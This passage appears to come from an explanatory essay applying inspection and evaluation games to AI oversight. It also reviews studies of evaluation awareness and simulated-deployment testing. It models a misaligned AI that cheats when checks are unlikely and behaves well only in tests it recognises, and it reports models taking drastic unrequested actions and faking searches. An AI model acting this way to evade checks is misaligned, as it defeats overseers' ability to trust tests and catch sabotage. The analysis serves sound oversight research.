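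Finally, the players know each other's priors. Garber and colleagues leave games with different priors to future work, and Tong makes the players' common belief common knowledge. The warehouse example shows that players who don't know each other's priors can make mistakes even when they have the same goals. Suppose requests are still not credible, but the operator's prior for a failing bracket is 0.40. The retrieval is then worth −78 to her, and she would stop it if the robot asked. A robot that thinks her prior is 0.30 stays silent, and the stack falls. If the robot makes the opposite mistake, it loses 100 on a request that she ignores. Knowing her prior may not be enough to avoid these errors, since the model that Arghal and colleagues tested had the user's exact beliefs and still underestimated how likely she was to delegate.

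## A checking game in which the AI knows the overseer's type

In the deference games, the AI and its overseer wanted the same thing, and in Tong's warehouse the operator could step in only if the robot asked. Now suppose the AI may have other goals and the overseer decides for herself when to check its work. The AI writes code for her, and both players know that it is misaligned with probability 0.4. An aligned AI always complies. On each task, a misaligned AI can comply or cheat, for example by adding a hidden back door. The overseer chooses whether to check without knowing what the AI has done, and a check always finds cheating in time to undo it.

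A check costs a careful overseer 1 and a busy one 6, perhaps because the busy one has to take people off urgent work. The two types are equally likely. The other payoffs are:

| | Misaligned AI's payoff | Overseer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| AI complies, no check | 0 | 0 |
| AI complies, check | 0 | Cost of the check |
| AI cheats, no check | 1 | 10 |
| AI cheats, check | −3 | Cost of the check |

Most of the results follow from two calculations:

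- If a misaligned AI cheats with probability q, the overseer faces cheating on 0.4q of her tasks. A check therefore saves her 10 × 0.4q = 4q on average, and she should make it if it costs her less than that.
- If the AI expects a check with probability c, cheating is worth (1 − c) × 1 − c × 3 = 1 − 4c to it. It should cheat if c is below 1/4.

The outcome depends on what the AI knows about the overseer and on whether she can commit to a checking rule. The table shows a misaligned AI's cheating rates and the average losses per task.

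| | Careful overseer checks | Busy overseer checks | AI cheats careful / busy | Loss, careful / busy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows only its own type | 1/2 | Never | 1/4 / 1/4 | 1 / 1 | 1 |
| AI knows her type | 1/4 | Never | 1/4 / always | 1 / 4 | 2.5 |
| AI also sees each check | Always | Never | Never / always | 1 / 4 | 2.5 |
| She commits to a known rule | 1/4 | 1/4 | Never / never | 0.25 / 1.5 | 0.875 |

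### When each player knows only its own type

The busy overseer never checks, because a check prevents a loss of at most 4 and takes 6 from her payoff. The careful overseer checks if q is above 1/4.

A misaligned AI cannot always cheat in equilibrium. If it did, every careful overseer would check, the AI would face a check half the time, and its payoff from cheating would be 1 − 4 × 0.5 = −1. It cannot always comply either, because then nobody would check and it would gain by cheating. So it cheats a quarter of the time, which makes the careful overseer indifferent between checking and not checking. She checks half of her tasks. Since only half of overseers are careful, the AI faces a check a quarter of the time, which makes it indifferent between cheating and complying.

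The AI then cheats on 10% of tasks, so the busy overseer loses 10 × 0.1 = 1 on average. The careful one also loses 1, whether she checks or not. The busy overseer is no worse off even though she doesn't check, because the AI cannot tell her from a careful one.

Game theorists call this an inspection game. Such games model an inspector with limited resources and someone who has an incentive to break the rules, and researchers have applied them to arms control, tax auditing, fare evasion and pollution (von Stengel, 2014, *Recursive Inspection Games*). *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies one to a model that answers prompts and a second model that audits it. In equilibrium, the audit rate is the first model's benefit from misbehaving divided by the gap between its rewards after a good and a bad audit verdict. In the checking game, the benefit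 is 1 and being caught lowers the AI's payoff from 1 to −3, a gap of 4, so the formula also gives a rate of 1/4.

Agarwal and colleagues add that training generally does not settle into this equilibrium. Each model gradually adjusts to the other's behaviour, and the two may never reach the equilibrium rates. The figures in the table are therefore useful for comparing cases, but they are a poor forecast of how often a particular AI would cheat.

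### When the AI knows her type

Suppose the AI can tell which type of overseer it has, perhaps from her complaints about the review backlog. It now always cheats a busy overseer. She still does not check, since she loses 10 × 0.4 = 4 by letting the cheating happen and would lose 6 by checking.

Against a careful overseer, the AI still cheats a quarter of the time and she still loses 1. But she now checks only a quarter of her tasks, because she no longer has to make up for the busy overseers who never check. The average loss rises from 1 to 2.5, entirely because the busy overseer loses more. A misaligned AI's expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.5.

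These figures assume that the overseer knows the AI can identify her type. If she did not know this, a careful overseer would still check half of her tasks, the AI would always comply with her, and she would lose only 0.5. The average loss would be 2.25. A careful overseer who learns that the AI can identify her therefore checks less and ends up worse off.

#### When hiding a type helps

Tax authorities also differ in how well or how cheaply they can audit, and taxpayers may not know which kind they face. In *Tax Compliance With Two-Sided Uncertainty*, Cronshaw and Alm (1995) compared a game in which only the authority knows its audit costs or abilities with one in which the taxpayer knows them too. They found that hiding this information from taxpayers may well reduce compliance.

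The checking game can produce the same result. If only 10% of overseers were careful, an AI that did not know which type it faced would always cheat, because overseers would check at most 10% of the time. An AI that knew would comply with careful overseers three quarters of the time. Either way, a careful overseer would lose 1 and a busy one would lose 4. Hiding her type protects a busy overseer only if at least a quarter of overseers are careful.

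In *Signaling with Audits* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014), the tax authority announces a binding audit rule, and taxpayers try to infer from it whether the authority's audits can find hidden income. A weak authority can sometimes announce the same rule as a strong one and get everyone to pay. This fails if the largest legal penalty is too low to deter taxpayers who know that the authority may be weak. It also fails if the penalty is so high that a strong authority does better by auditing a little less, letting people evade and collecting the penalties.

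This imitation leaves the strong authority worse off, because it has to audit more often to deter people who doubt its strength. In the checking game, the careful overseer also checks more often when the AI cannot identify her, but her loss stays at 1 because the AI cheats just often enough to make each check worthwhile.

### When the AI also sees each check

An AI might also see, before it acts, whether a check is coming, for instance because a reviewer has already opened the file. It then knows the draw as well as the rule, so it complies when a check is coming and cheats otherwise.

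Every check now prevents cheating, so it saves the overseer 4. The careful overseer checks every time and loses 1, while the busy one never checks and loses 4. The average loss is 2.5, the same as before.

The careful overseer's loss does not rise. When the AI knew her type, she was indifferent between her options, so she was already losing as much as she would have lost by checking every task, which she now does. Her loss used to come from checking a quarter of her tasks and from undetected cheating on 7.5% of them. Now it comes entirely from checking, and no cheating occurs.

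This result also requires her to know what the AI can see. A careful overseer who didn't know that the AI could see the checks would still check a quarter of her tasks. She would lose 0.25 on checks and 0.75 × 4 = 3 on cheating, a total more than three times what she loses if she knows. Unawareness therefore hurts her when the AI sees the draw, although it helped her slightly when the AI knew only her type.

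According to *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015), most models of physical security, including those behind security systems in use, assume that an attacker knows how often guards protect each target but not which targets they are protecting at the moment.

### When she commits to a rule

So far, the overseer has checked only when it suited her. Now suppose she can make a *commitment*, a publicly known rule that she will follow even when she would later prefer not to. Both types commit to checking a random quarter of their tasks. The AI knows the rule but not which tasks she will check.

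A misaligned AI now gets 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0 from cheating, the same as from complying. If the overseer checks even slightly more often, the AI strictly prefers to comply. The careful overseer loses 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 and the busy one 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, for an average of 0.875. That is less than the 2.5 they lose when the AI knows their types and they make no commitment, and less than the 1 they lose when it doesn't know their types.

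Von Stengel, building on earlier work by Michael Maschler, proved a general version of this result. In a standard two-by-two inspection game, the inspector does best by committing to the equilibrium inspection rate. The other player then complies instead of randomising, the inspector is strictly better off, and the other player's payoff is unchanged. The careful overseer likewise checks a quarter of her tasks with or without commitment, and commitment cuts her loss from 1 to 0.25.

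The theorem covers only inspectors who would want to inspect if they expected a violation, so it does not apply to the busy overseer, who would not check even if every misaligned AI cheated. Commitment helps her by making her carry out checks she would otherwise never make.

#### Why the draw must stay hidden

Conitzer (2016) explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* why a randomised rule can be worth more than any fixed action. Committing to a random rule differs from choosing at random which action to commit to, because the other player sees the result of that choice before moving. In the checking game, an AI that saw each draw would cheat on every unchecked task. An overseer who committed to checking a quarter of her tasks would then lose 3.25 if careful and 4.5 if busy.

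Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer (2014), in *On the value of commitment*, measure the benefit of committing to a fixed action separately from that of committing to a randomised one. When the AI knows the overseer's type, neither type gains by committing to a fixed action, so their whole gain from commitment comes from randomising. The careful overseer would lose 1 by always checking and the busy one would lose 4 by never checking, which is what each loses without commitment.

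#### Why the rule must bind her

Once the AI complies, checks find nothing, so the busy overseer would like to skip them and save 6 on each. An AI that expected this would go back to cheating. Conitzer points out that merely announcing a plan does not help a player who has a reason to abandon it. Von Stengel describes the inspector using a roulette wheel or another device whose probabilities the other side can verify. Similarly, an organisation could let a program choose which tasks to check and prevent individual overseers from overriding it.

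A fixed budget of checks creates another problem, because the AI can count the checks already made. Suppose an overseer has one check for two tasks. If she uses it on the first task, a misaligned AI can safely cheat on the second. By von Stengel's formula, she should check the first task with probability 1/5 and otherwise save the check for the second. Cheating on the first task is worth 1 − 4/5 = 1/5 to the AI. Complying is also worth 1/5, because the AI has a 1/5 chance of being able to cheat safely on the second task. If she commits to this rule, the AI complies until the check is gone. Giving each task a separate one-in-four chance of a check would prevent all cheating and use only half a check on average.

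#### A known rule and a hidden type

An overseer benefits only from the AI knowing the checking rule, not from it knowing her type. Suppose that an organisation commits to checking a quarter of all tasks but gives every check to careful overseers, who check half of theirs. If the AI cannot tell whose task it has, it complies. Careful overseers then lose 0.5 and busy ones lose nothing, for an average loss of 0.25. If the AI can identify the busy overseers, it cheats them every time. So even when overseers can commit, their average loss is 0.625 higher if the AI knows their type (0.875 rather than 0.25).

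An overseer sometimes has to choose between hiding her type and committing in public. Guo, An and colleagues study this choice in *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, using the example of a police station that has one patrol unit on weak days and two on strong days, which are equally likely. The station protects three districts. The police lose 12 if an attack succeeds in either of the first two districts and 2 if it succeeds in the third, and the attacker gains what they lose.

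If the police reveal their strength and commit to a random patrol, they lose 6 on average on weak days and 1.5 on strong ones. If they disguise the second unit, an attacker who sees one unit cannot tell whether the day is weak or strong and still attacks one of the two valuable districts. On strong days the police have covered both, so they lose nothing. Guo and colleagues then change one payoff so that the police gain 8 by stopping an attack on the third district. Commitment now gives the police 0.5 on strong days, compared with 0 for secrecy. Guo and colleagues conclude that secrecy tends to be better when one side's gain is close to the other's loss.

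In the checking game, too, public commitment can be better or worse than hiding the overseer's type. If the busy overseer lost 8 from a check instead of 6, public commitment by both types would lead to an average loss of 1.125, compared with 1 if they hid their types and committed to nothing. Even at 6, the busy overseer would rather hide her type, because she loses 1 by hiding and 1.5 by committing.

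#### How the AI learns the rule

Whether checking deters the AI depends on how often the AI believes it will be checked. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), which studies audits of people who game a scoring system, makes this explicit by replacing the true audit rate with the believed one when the audit rule is hidden. An AI that has read an organisation's procedures may therefore be easier to deter than one that has to guess.

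Suppose an AI estimates a careful overseer's checking rate from her last four tasks. If she checks a quarter of her tasks, there is a 32% chance that she checked none of those four, in which case a misaligned AI cheats. Her average loss rises to about 1.2, so she would have done better without a commitment. She could reduce the loss to about 0.63 by checking half of her tasks.

*Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) gives an example in which the benefit of commitment disappears when the other player sees only a limited number of past actions. However, *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) reviews a debate about noisy observation and reports that players who commit to randomised strategies keep their advantage. The overseer's safest course is to publish its checking rule and let the AI verify it.

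### How much she must know about the AI's goals

The rate of 1/4 works only because a misaligned AI gains 1 by cheating. For an AI that gains g, cheating is worth (1 − c)g − 3c, so the overseer has to check at a rate of at least

c = g / (g + 3)

If g is 9, the overseer must check at a rate of 3/4 to deter the AI. The careful overseer then loses 0.75, which is still less than she would lose by doing anything else. The busy overseer would lose 4.5 at that rate but only 4 if she never checked, so she doesn't try to deter the AI. Deterring it is better for her only if g is below 6.

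A large gain from cheating also removes the protection the busy overseer had when the AI did not know her type. Even if every careful overseer checks every task, the AI faces a check only half the time. When g is 9, cheating is worth 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 3 = 3 to the AI, so it always cheats. The careful overseer loses 1 and the busy one 4, just as they would if the AI knew their types. This happens whenever g is above 3, so what such an AI knows about the overseer no longer affects her loss unless she can commit.

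An overseer who can commit has to choose a rate without knowing g. Suppose that a misaligned AI is equally likely to gain 1 or 9, and that both players know these odds. The overseer's expected losses are:

| Rate of checking | AIs deterred | Careful overseer's loss | Busy overseer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 4 | 4 |
| 1/4 | Those that gain 1 | 1.75 | 3 |
| 3/4 | All | 0.75 | 4.5 |

The careful overseer chooses 3/4 and stops all cheating. The busy one chooses 1/4 and accepts that the more strongly motivated AIs will always cheat. If they could learn g before setting a rate, their average losses would be 0.5 and 2.75. Not knowing g therefore raises each one's average loss by 0.25, even though the prior is common and correct. If the overseer's odds were wrong, she might also choose the wrong rate.

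She might try to learn g from how the AI behaves. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) shows that a player can gain by acting as if it had different payoffs, which leads the other side to commit to the wrong rule. An AI that gains 9 could comply for a while under a checking rate of 1/4 to keep her from raising the rate. The best rule can also be hard to compute in richer games, and *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) notes that this is known to be the case with as few as two other players.

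Not knowing the AI's goals does less harm when checks cost little. The careful overseer can deter an AI with any g by checking every task, at a cost of 1. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal who has to choose among several options and can ask an agent whose goals she does not know. She either inspects a single option that the agent proposes or chooses without the agent's help, whichever method is better. If asking is free, this guarantees her at least a third of what the best possible rule could guarantee someone who doesn't know the agent's goals. The result depends on her knowing how valuable each option is likely to be to her and what each inspection costs.

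#### Larger penalties

An overseer who does not know g might increase the AI's penalty for being caught. If the AI lost 9 instead of 3, checking a tenth of tasks would deter an AI that gains 1 by cheating. But without commitment, a careful overseer whose type the AI knows would then check only a tenth of her tasks. The AI would still cheat a quarter of the time, and she would still lose 1. If overseers could commit to a checking rate, her loss would fall to 0.1 and the busy overseer's to 0.6.

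Agarwal and colleagues identify the same trade-off in training, where a stronger penalty deters misbehaviour but also weakens the auditor's incentive to check. They address this by continually adjusting both models' rewards. They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with one agent solving programming problems and another checking its code. Hallucinations fell by 52% relative to their best baselines. The method requires control of both models' training, so it could not help an overseer who only uses a finished model.

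### When the AI is on the overseer's side

An AI that knows its overseer's type can harm her even if it wants to help. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, study games with a defender, an attacker and an AI that advises the defender. In one of their examples, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. The AI knows which and can reveal it publicly, with proof. The attacker then chooses what to do. The payoffs depend on his choice and on her type:

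| Attacker's choice | Her payoff if strong | Her payoff if weak | His payoff if she is strong | His payoff if she is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0 | −10 | −2 | 3 |
| Minor attack | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| No attack | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker does not know the defender's type. On average, a major attack is worth 0.5 to him, a minor attack 1.5 and no attack 1, so he makes a minor attack and the defender gets 2.

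With the AI present, the AI always reveals when the defender is strong, because she is then better off: the attacker does not attack and she gets 3. Its silence therefore shows that the defender is weak, and the attacker responds with a major attack, which gives her −10. The defender's average payoff is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 10 = −3.5.

The weak defender is in the position of the busy overseer, who was safe only while she looked like a careful one. In the checking game, the AI itself takes advantage of the overseer. Here, the AI does its best for the defender in each situation, and the harm comes from an attacker who knows that it will. If the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing, the weak defender's payoff would return to 2. In the checking game, it was a commitment by the overseer that would help.

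Speaking to the defender in private would not always solve the problem. In a second example, the defender can guess a hidden fact or decline to guess. Without advice, she declines, the attacker chooses his best response, and she gets 3. If an AI can tell her the fact, the attacker expects her to guess correctly and chooses a different response, so she gets only 2.

Mattsson and colleagues' main theorem is about computation rather than private information. It covers games in which the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, and assumes that the attacker can read all the AI's advice and compute at least as much as the defender can. In nearly all such games, knowing the defender's best strategy makes the attacker's much easier to compute. So if the AI always tells the defender enough to find her best strategy, the attacker can always use that advice to find his own.

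The two examples prove that a knowledgeable, helpful AI can hurt the person it advises, but they don't prove that it usually does. They also show why results about one overseer and one AI may not hold when outsiders are watching. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* proves that in two-player games, a player who can commit does at least as well as in equilibrium without commitment, and reports that most of its conclusions fail with three or more players. Mattsson and colleagues assume that the attacker and defender share a prior, and leave different priors to future research.

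## Tests that the AI may recognise

In the checking game, every check covered a real task, so an overseer who found a back door could remove it before it did harm. A test instead uses a task she has written or copied for the purpose. Nothing the AI does in a test has effects outside it, so she learns something useful only if the AI would behave the same way in deployment, when people use it for real work. If the AI can tell tests from real work, even a perfect test record may be a poor guide to what it will do later.

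### The evaluation game

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an AI coding assistant whose prior probability of being misaligned is 0.5. The overseer runs it on 1,000 tests. If it passes them all, she deploys it, and people use it 10,000 times. On each task, the AI either complies by writing secure code or defects by writing code with a security vulnerability. An aligned AI always complies, while a misaligned one wants to defect in deployment. The overseer notices every defection in a test.

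Suppose a misaligned AI defects on 1% of all tasks, whether or not they are tests. It passes 1,000 tests with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. If the odds that the AI is misaligned start out even, a perfect record lowers them to less than 1 in 20,000. Kovařík and colleagues call this argument the naive safety case, because it assumes the AI does not adapt its behaviour to the tests.

At the other extreme, a misaligned AI that recognises every test complies in all of them and defects in deployment. Since aligned and misaligned AIs both pass, the probability that the overseer assigns to misalignment stays at 0.5 however many tests she runs.

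Now suppose that the tests look exactly like real work and that the AI remembers nothing from one task to the next. Game theorists call such forgetting *imperfect recall*. A developer can impose it by resetting the AI after each task or by running fresh copies. The AI then cannot treat tests differently, and can choose only one probability p of defecting on any task. If it receives 1 for each defection in deployment and 0 for everything else, its expected payoff is

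(1 − p)^1000 × 10,000p

The first factor is its chance of passing, and the second is how often it then defects. The derivative with respect to p is

10,000 × (1 − p)^999 × [(1 − p) − 1,000p]

This is zero when 1 − p = 1,000p, so the best rate of defection is p = 1/1,001. At that rate, the AI passes with probability (1,000/1,001)^1000, or about 37%, and then introduces about ten vulnerabilities.

| Misaligned AI's behaviour | Chance of passing | Probability of misalignment after a pass | Vulnerabilities if misaligned and deployed |
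|---|---|---|---|
| Defects on 1% of all tasks | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Cannot recognise tests | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

With 10,000 tests that the AI could not recognise, its best rate of defection would fall to 1/10,001. It would introduce one vulnerability instead of ten, but its chance of passing would still be 37%. In this version of the game, more tests make a misaligned AI behave better without making the overseer more likely to catch it.

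That result depends on the AI being indifferent between complying in deployment and not being there at all. If it receives u each time it complies in deployment, its best rate of defection after N tests is

p = 1 − [1 / (1 − u)] × [N / (N + 1)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose that u is −0.01, so that complying is slightly unpleasant for the AI. It then defects on about 1.1% of tasks and passes 1,000 tests only once in 57,000 attempts. If u is 0.01, it never defects, because it would rather comply 10,000 times than risk losing its place. A difference in the AI's goals that is too small for most overseers to know about can therefore decide whether testing catches nearly every misaligned AI or catches none and keeps them all harmless.

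### When the AI sees occasional clues

Real systems probably fall somewhere between always recognising tests and never recognising them. Kovařík and colleagues consider an AI that sometimes sees proof that it is in a test, sometimes sees proof that it is in deployment, and otherwise sees nothing informative. A misaligned AI complies when it sees proof of a test and defects when it sees proof of deployment, so the value of the tests depends on what it does when it sees neither.

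Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, derived the answer. Suppose that u is 0, that tests never contain clues, and that a share q of real tasks do. On tasks without a clue, the AI does best to comply with probability

N / [(N + 1)(1 − q)]

or always, if this is above 1. With 1,000 tests, that happens once q reaches 1/1,001. If q is 1%, for example, the AI complies in every test and defects on about 100 of the 10,000 real tasks. A million tests would not catch it either, because seeing no clue is always a good enough reason for it to comply.

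For smaller values of q, extra tests can even reduce the chance of catching the AI. The following figures are for a clue in one real task out of 2,000:

| Number of tests | Chance of catching a misaligned AI | Vulnerabilities if it is deployed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 39% | 10 |
| 2,000 or more | 0% | 5 |

More tests make it riskier for the AI to defect when it has no evidence about whether a task is a test, so it relies more on defecting on tasks it is certain are not tests. The overseer still benefits from better behaviour as tests are added, but only until the AI defects solely on those tasks.

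Clues in the tests have a different effect. Suppose that 99% of tests are recognisable and that real tasks contain no clues. An AI that sees no clue has reason to think it is in deployment, and its best response is to defect on about 10% of such tasks. If it passes the tests, it introduces about 1,000 vulnerabilities. The 1,000 tests are about as effective as ten that it could not recognise. Running 10,000 of them would reduce vulnerabilities to about 100. An overseer can therefore make up for unrealistic tests by running more of them, but that does not help if real work has features that her tests never reproduce.

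More tests also don't help if the overseer fails to notice some kinds of harm. Kovařík and colleagues add a third action, which serves a misaligned AI's goals but looks like compliance to her. A misaligned AI with that option never truly complies, even if it cannot recognise any of the tests.

### Screening and discipline

Chen and colleagues analysed a similar game with one real task after the tests. The overseer gains G if the AI takes the good action in deployment and loses 1 if it takes the bad one. A misaligned AI gains R from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one. Both receive 0 if the overseer does not deploy the AI. When the AI cannot tell tests from the real task, testing can help in two ways. It can *screen* misaligned AIs by leading them to take the bad action before she decides whether to deploy them, and it can *discipline* those she deploys by leading them to take the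 good action more often than they would prefer.

If the overseer deploys the AI only after a perfect record, a misaligned AI takes the good action with probability

[N / (N + 1)] × [R / (R + 1)]

The misaligned AI never takes the good action at a rate above R/(R + 1), because at that rate deployment would be worth nothing to it. If R is 1, it takes the good action slightly less than half the time and passes ten tests in a row about four times in 10,000. If R is 9, it passes ten in a row 13% of the time and 50 in a row 0.2% of the time. Chen and colleagues prove that with enough tests, the overseer can screen out misaligned AIs almost perfectly. She does not need to commit to a rule in advance, because she would not want to deploy an AI after seeing it take a bad action.

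She sometimes does better by deploying misaligned AIs too. If R is 9 and G is 1, a misaligned AI that takes the good action 90% of the time is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to her. She can get close to this by running many tests and deploying any AI whose share of good actions exceeds a threshold just under 90%. If half of all AIs are misaligned, her expected payoff approaches 0.9, compared with 0.5 from deploying only aligned ones.

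This second strategy works only if the overseer can commit to it. Once a misaligned AI behaves well enough to be worth deploying, she prefers to deploy it regardless of its test results, and an AI that expected her to do so would stop behaving well. Without commitment, she can get at most 0.5.

Commitment matters even more when the AI remembers its earlier tests. If the overseer can commit to choosing the number of tests at random, she can keep such an AI uncertain and do as well as before. If she cannot, the tests do not help her, because at some point in the sequence a misaligned AI with a perfect record is certain to take the bad action next. If she reaches that point, the record gives her no more reason to trust the AI than her prior did, so she goes ahead with deployment only if she would have done so without any tests.

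Chen and colleagues also prove that screening can still work when the AI partly recognises tests. With enough tests, it becomes almost perfect if everything the AI might observe in deployment also has some minimum chance of appearing in a test. Clues that occur only in deployment violate this condition. Even then, screening works in the limit if such clues appear in fewer than 1/(R + 1) of real tasks, which is half of them when R is 1. In the earlier example, a clue in 1% of tasks defeated any number of tests. Screening tolerates far more clues here because complying lowers this AI's payoff, so waiting for a clue that may never come is not worthwhile.

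None of this applies unless the overseer can imitate the task convincingly and judge the result. Chen and colleagues doubt that she can do both for long projects with high economic value. *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies how a designer who cannot tell an aligned AI from a misaligned one can limit the harm without tests, by controlling the AI's information and discretion.

### What each player has to know

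In these games, the AI is not told whether a task is a test, but it is assumed to know nearly everything else. The prior, the number of tests, the deployment rule and the odds of seeing a clue are all common knowledge. Chen and colleagues state that the AI knows or can infer the game's structure but does not know where in the game it is.

To interpret a perfect test record, the overseer has to know how many tests the AI believed she was running. Suppose she runs 1,000 tests that the AI cannot recognise. If a misaligned AI believes there are only 100, it defects on about 1% of tasks and passes all 1,000 tests about once in 21,000 attempts. If it believes there are 10,000, it passes them all 90% of the time. In that case, the overseer should still assign a 47.5% probability to the AI being misaligned after a perfect record, whereas 27% would be right if the AI knew the true number.

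She also has to know how well the AI recognises tests. If she thinks it equally likely that the AI recognises every test and that it recognises none, a misaligned AI passes them all with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.37 = 0.68, and after a perfect record she puts the probability of misalignment at 41%. The AI may know better than she does how likely it is to recognise tests, since that depends on what it notices.

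The prior matters mainly to the overseer, who needs it to interpret the results. If she has committed to a rule, the AI can work out its best response without knowing her prior. Otherwise, her prior affects whether she would deploy the AI after a perfect record, so the AI has to know it too.

### Measured evaluation awareness

Researchers measure a model's *evaluation awareness* mainly by asking it whether a conversation is a test or by counting how often it raises the possibility unprompted. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) treat unprompted mentions as a lower bound on awareness and prompted recognition as closer to an upper bound. The two measures can differ widely. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that models that do not reason before answering mention tests less than 1% of the time, but their behaviour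 does not clearly suggest that they are unaware.

When researchers ask models whether a conversation is a test, the models do much better than chance. *EvalDetectBench* cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts, where the best result corresponds to an 83% chance that the model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. For tasks in which the model acts as an agent, the figure was 95%. In all six models studied in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could also partly separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the model's activations.

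#### The task and its surroundings

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in an AI company. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built the tests, in which a second model simulated the user and the results of the assistant's commands. The researchers found no sabotage, although two of the models often refused to help.

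The researchers then checked whether the models had noticed the tests. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers could not read its reasoning. Models that mentioned a possible test were not necessarily convinced of it, and they often went on to treat the situation as real.

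To find out what the models were reacting to, Souly and colleagues took tasks from their own staff's real coding sessions and ran them in the simulated environment. When asked which of two transcripts came from a test, most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But they could distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real sessions. Their explanations often cited the high stakes and sensitive subject matter, so they were identifying these tests more from the task than from flaws in the simulation.

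This kind of suspicion does not always make a test useless. If an AI company gave a model the same sensitive task in deployment, the model might suspect a test there too, and would then have no reason to behave differently. In the evaluation game, a feature is a clue only if it is more common in tests than in real work. Sensitive tasks are currently more common in tests, because companies rarely give them to models. Souly and colleagues also accept that these tests could not rule out a model that would sabotage research only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it.

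#### Tests made from real conversations

One way to make tests match deployment is to build them from real conversations. Researchers at OpenAI did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a particular user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They removed identifying details first and used only conversations from people who allowed it.

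The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. *Metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how others oversee or grade it, occurred in 62–76% of the tests for misaligned behaviour and 0.12% of real conversations. For the simulated conversations, every measure of awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

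If 98.9% of tests gave the AI certain proof that it was being tested, 1,000 of them would be about as useful as 11 unrecognisable tests in the evaluation game. That comparison is too pessimistic, because GPT-5.2 made these judgements at researchers' request, and a model that trusted those judgements completely would mistake about one in 19 real conversations for a test. Even so, the figures suggest that a large number of traditional tests can give an overseer much less information than the same number of unrecognisable ones.

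Simulated deployment also produces forecasts that an overseer can check after release. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that allowed a comparison, it was right 92% of the time, against 54% for tests made from prompts that had caused trouble before. But for GPT-5.4, it was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

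This method addresses clues that occur only in deployment, since a feature of past conversations will also appear in tests made from them. It cannot reproduce new features, such as a tool the company adds later. Rare failures are also hard to find, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

Tasks that involve many actions are harder to simulate, because the results depend on files and services outside the conversation. In a study of OpenAI employees' coding sessions, a model had to pick the real continuation over a simulated one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help. When the simulator could use the original conversation, the code as it stood at that point, past command results and read-only network access, the error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from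 guessing.

#### Making simulations more realistic

An outside evaluator usually has no access to private conversations, and many dangerous situations are too rare to appear in them. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore tried to make invented scenarios more realistic. In one technique, the model that simulates the environment drafts several versions of each step, and a copy of the model under test criticises them and picks the most realistic. In the other, the model under test works inside the coding software that people use with it.

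The researchers showed models one test transcript and one real transcript and asked which was more realistic. If the models could not tell them apart, they would choose the test half the time. The first technique produced these results:

| Model under test | Test chosen as more realistic, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
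| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The improvement is real, but all four models still recognised most of the tests. The sensitive subject matter explains only part of this. When Ahlqvist and colleagues recreated 50 ordinary coding sessions using each technique alone, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 still chose the test less than 20% of the time. Souly and colleagues found that older models were close to chance on ordinary tasks, but the two studies used different simulations and comparisons.

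Greater realism also changed which kinds of misbehaviour appeared. GPT-5.5 scored lower for concerning behaviour in the more realistic tests. Much of its score in the original tests came from drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, whereas in the realistic tests it raised its concerns inside the organisation. Sonnet 4.6 scored higher in the realistic tests because it more often went along with harmful requests that were part of routine work. Unrealistic tests can therefore exaggerate some risks and miss others, even when the AI is not trying to mislead anyone.

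The first technique is awkward for an overseer who suspects misalignment, because a copy of the suspected model helps to design the test. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign that any model exploited this, but they did not investigate whether any had.

### How much a good result is worth

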